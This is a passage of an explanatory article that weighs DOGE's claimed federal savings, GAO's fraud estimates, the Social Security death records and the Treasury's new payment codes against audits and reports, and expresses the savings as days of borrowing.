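Canceling a contract reduces borrowing only if the agency does not spend the money on something else. Agencies can often do that, and Congress has to pass a law to take the money back permanently. In July 2025, Congress took back about $9 billion this way, mostly from foreign aid.

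According to GAO, the amount the government committed to contracts, grants and leases rose from $1,971 billion in fiscal 2024 to $2,040 billion in fiscal 2025. Only leases fell, from $5.78 billion to $5.75 billion. DOGE may still have saved money, since spending might have risen faster without it. Interest, Medicare and defense, which DOGE's cuts hardly affected, account for more than half of the rise in total spending in fiscal 2026.

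### What the cuts cost

DOGE's savings figures leave out most of the costs of making the cuts. When the government ends a contract early, it often has to pay for work in progress and other settlement costs. In one case GAO found, the government gave notice that it was canceling a lease, then changed its mind. The landlord refused to restore the lease, and the new one costs over $1.5 million a year more.

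Techdirt's *DOGE's "Efficiency" Theater* (2025) reported that a Senate investigation put DOGE's waste at $21.7 billion. The figure comes from Democrats, and Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated it when GAO published its audit, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. Most of it was pay for people who were not working, either because they had agreed to resign after several months on full pay or because agencies had put them on leave. The government would have paid them anyway if DOGE had left them in their jobs, so the public lost their work but the deficit was no larger. Subtracting the full $21.7 billion from DOGE's savings would therefore be a mistake.

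Other costs did add to spending. Agencies had to rehire some of the people they had fired, including nuclear weapons specialists, and to defend the cuts in court. Judges ordered them to restore some jobs and grants.

Lost tax revenue could cost more than any of this. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Auditors who examine complicated returns usually bring in several times what they cost, and people may pay less tax if they think an audit is unlikely. If weaker enforcement reduced federal revenue by half a percent, the government would lose $27 billion every year, slightly more than the claimed savings on all the contracts that agencies ended.

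### Savings as days of borrowing

The fiscal 2026 deficit came to about $5.5 billion a day, so DOGE's $215 billion equals 39 days of borrowing.

The effect on the debt ratio lasts longer, because economic growth offsets about two-thirds of the borrowing each year. In the earlier worked example, the ratio rises from 100 to about 121 percent in ten years. The last two columns of the table show how much longer it would take to reach that level with the savings. Savings that recur every year grow with the economy.

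| Savings | Amount | Days of borrowing | Delay if saved once | Delay if saved every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE's total | $215 billion | 39 | 4 months | Almost 5 years |
| Contracts, grants and leases | $110 billion | 20 | 2 months | 2 years |
| Contracts at least partly ended | $26 billion | 5 | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Found by auditors in 21 contracts and all leases | $0.11 billion | Half an hour | 1 to 2 hours | Less than a day |

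The bottom row is a minimum, because GAO checked so few contracts in detail. The third row is probably too high for those contracts, because it uses DOGE's own values, but it leaves out grants and staff cuts.

Whether savings recur matters more than which total is right. A permanent saving of $26 billion a year would delay the debt's growth for longer than a single saving of $215 billion. Most of DOGE's contract savings are one-time savings, because a contract's spending limit covers several years and DOGE counted all those years together. Staff cuts and better payment controls could save money every year, so Musk's case for buying time depends mainly on them.

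### The half-trillion-dollar fraud estimate

Musk says the potential savings are much larger than what DOGE achieved. When Patel asked him how much fraud there was, he cited a GAO estimate of "roughly half a trillion dollars". The White House's *ICYMI* (2025) quotes Tom Krause of the DOGE team stating a similar figure as fact: "There's $500 billion of fraud every year".

The half-trillion-dollar figure comes from a real estimate but is close to the top of its range. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) estimates that the federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, or 3 to 7 percent of the money it committed to spend.

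GAO began with investigation records and other fraud reports from 12 agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal commitments. It sorted fraud into cases that a court or agency had ruled on, suspected cases, and undetected cases. There are no records of undetected fraud, so GAO tried several assumptions about how it relates to detected fraud. A computer then drew a random value from the plausible range for each input, added up the losses, and repeated this many times. The published range covers the middle 90 percent of the results.

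This is a reasonable way to handle poor data, and the result is similar to some estimates for other governments and organizations. But the range depends heavily on GAO's assumptions about undetected fraud. GAO also links the upper end to high-risk conditions such as the pandemic, when the government sent out large sums quickly with few checks. It estimates that fraud took 11 to 15 percent of unemployment insurance payments between April 2020 and May 2023. GAO warns against using the range to predict fraud in later years.

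Musk told Patel to look at a report issued during the Biden administration rather than take his word for it. But the report came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and President Biden's budget office called GAO's fraud estimate implausible. The budget office argued that interest payments and other large parts of the budget carry little or no risk of fraud, so GAO's top figure would require extremely high fraud rates everywhere else. It also objected that GAO had used a simulation instead of adding up losses program by program.

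GAO replied that every program carries some risk, that its data came from real cases, and that nobody should apply a government-wide percentage to part of the budget. A rough calculation still supports the budget office's objection to the upper estimate. GAO's data cover about $8 trillion of commitments a year. If half of that were almost free of fraud, losses of $521 billion would mean a fraud rate of 13 percent in the other half, similar to the rate for unemployment insurance during the pandemic. The lower estimate would mean a rate of about 6 percent, which is high but easier to believe.

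Even $233 billion a year is more than DOGE's claimed total, and it equals 43 days of borrowing. Musk is right that fraud is a large problem. But the estimate measures losses, and the government can recover or prevent only some of them. The most uncertain part of the estimate is fraud that investigators have never found.

### Patel's figure for Social Security

Patel replied that an inspector general had found only about $70 billion of Social Security fraud over seven years, or $10 billion a year, and asked where the other $490 billion was. His figure matches SSA OIG (2024), a report by the Social Security Administration's inspector general, which found $71.8 billion of improper payments over the eight fiscal years from 2015 to 2022, or about $9 billion a year. These payments were 0.84 percent of the benefits paid.

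Improper payments are not the same as fraud. Most were overpayments, but they also include underpayments, and some were honest mistakes. Estimates of improper payments can also miss fraud, because reviewers check whether the right documents are in the file and may not notice that one is forged. Patel was also comparing one program with an estimate for the whole government. His figure therefore does little to disprove GAO's estimate, though it suggests that Social Security is a poor place to look for hundreds of billions in savings.

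### People over 115 in the Social Security records

Musk also told Patel that Social Security had 20 million people marked as alive who were over 115 and "definitely dead". The records were badly out of date, but he gave the wrong age cutoff. The Hill's *How many people over 100 receive Social Security benefits?* reports that the chart he had posted in February 2025 showed more than 20 million people over 100.

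A 2023 audit by SSA OIG had already found 18.9 million people aged 100 or older with no death recorded in the Numident, SSA's master file of Social Security numbers. About 86,000 people of that age were living in the United States at the time. An earlier SSA OIG audit had found more than 400,000 cases in which SSA knew a person had died and had stopped the benefits but had not updated the Numident.

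Almost none of these people were receiving benefits, according to the inspector general, quoted in Fortune (2025). Fortune adds that since 2015 the agency has automatically stopped payments to anyone over 115. The Hill reports that about 90,000 retirees aged 99 or older received benefits in December 2024. That is close to the number of people that old who were alive.

Some payments do go to dead people. PolitiFact reports that the inspector general found about $300 million of them over roughly two decades, and that the agency recovered about a third. The full $300 million is less than the federal government borrows in an hour and a half.

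When Patel asked whether the people on the list were being paid, Musk said that some were, but that the main fraud was a "bank shot", in which criminals use the Social Security number of a dead person who is listed as alive, and other agencies check the database and approve the payment. This could work, because other agencies rely on Social Security's death records. But when Patel asked how much fraud happens this way, Musk gave the estimate for the whole government instead. SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information Numident* recommends ways to fix the records but lists no savings from them.

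DOGE did fix much of the problem. NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed 'Major Cleanup' of Social Security Records* (2025) reports that in May 2025 DOGE announced the Social Security Administration had marked 12.3 million people aged 120 or older as dead after an 11-week cleanup. The agency had previously refused to do this because it would cost more than $9 million. *What dead people?*, on the blog govintegrity, points out that DOGE was essentially carrying out the inspector general's recommendation. The cleanup was worth doing because accurate death records make identity fraud harder, but nobody has shown that it saved a significant amount.

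### Mandatory payment codes

The largest lasting saving Musk claims comes from a change at the Treasury. He told Patel that its main payment computer sends out $5 trillion a year, and that many payments had neither an explanation nor a code linking them to money Congress had approved. DOGE made both mandatory, which he said would "probably" save $100 billion to $200 billion a year. That would cover 18 to 37 days of borrowing each year.

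Musk did not explain where the estimate came from. Fortune quotes his February 2025 post about a related guess. He said he had asked people at the Treasury how much of a group of suspicious benefit payments was obvious fraud, and "the consensus in the room was about half", or $50 billion a year. An informal guess by officials is a reason to investigate but not evidence that the money was stolen.

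The new rule could save some money, because officials who have to enter a code and a reason for each payment are more likely to notice mistakes. 700WLW's *Elon Musk Talks Cutting Government Waste With Ted Cruz On 'Verdict' Podcast* (2025) reports that Musk told Senator Cruz about an agency that had meant to end a contract but forgot, so the company kept getting paid. The codes would also help auditors trace where the money went.

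But a payment can be correct even if its code is missing, and most officials can supply the code and carry on paying. To save $100 billion, the rule would have to stop 2 percent of all the money passing through the system. It would also do little against the kind of fraud in GAO's estimate. If someone lies to get a disability benefit and the agency approves it, the agency sends the payment with a valid code.

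The budget shows no obvious sign of savings on this scale. Federal spending apart from interest rose by about $300 billion in fiscal 2026, the first full year after the change. It might have risen by $400 billion or $500 billion without the change, but Musk has given no evidence of this.

### Whether 10 percent of spending is waste

When Patel pressed him, Musk tried to estimate waste and fraud from first principles. He said that calling the government 90 percent efficient would be generous. Since it spends $7.5 trillion a year, even that would mean $750 billion of waste and fraud.

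The multiplication is right, but the 90 percent is a guess. An imperfect government could be 97 percent efficient, which would put the figure at $225 billion, or 80 percent efficient, which would put it at $1.5 trillion. Nothing in the argument supports one rate over another. The calculation also applies the same rate to all spending, including more than $1 trillion of interest that the government has to pay in full.

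Musk's comparison with PayPal is better. He said the company had struggled to keep fraud down to about 1 percent of payments, and that a less careful organization would surely lose more. GAO's fraud estimate of 3 to 7 percent fits that reasoning. The top of that range is still below Musk's 10 percent, but his figure included waste as well as fraud.

Waste is also harder to cut than fraud, because people disagree about what it is. Musk told Cruz that about 80 percent of DOGE's cuts were waste and 20 percent might be fraud. One administration may cut a foreign aid grant as waste, and the next could restore it because it considers the grant necessary.

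He also told Patel that most fraud is in Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and disability payments. If he is right, DOGE was unlikely to find it by canceling office leases and consulting contracts.

### The best case for DOGE

DOGE's strongest claim to have delayed the debt problem is its staff cuts. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly 250,000 people in 2025. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the government would save about $37.5 billion annually. In the worked example, that delays the rise in the debt ratio by about seven months. The saving lasts only if later administrations do not refill the jobs and agencies do not pay contractors to do the same work.

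If better payment controls, such as the new codes and cleaner death records, prevented a tenth of the fraud in GAO's lower estimate, they would save another $23 billion a year. Together with the staff cuts, they would save about $61 billion a year, enough to delay the rise in the debt ratio by about a year. Losing half a percent of tax revenue would cancel almost half of that saving.

DOGE may also have failed to count some savings. It claimed no savings for 5,812 contracts on its list. GAO looked at four of these and found that agencies had acted on two in ways that could reduce spending.

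A year's delay is therefore possible under generous assumptions, though no audit has confirmed savings large enough to produce it. The savings would also take a decade to add up to that delay. By mid-2027, when Musk expects the AI boom to have begun, savings of $61 billion a year would have lowered the debt ratio by less than half a percentage point.
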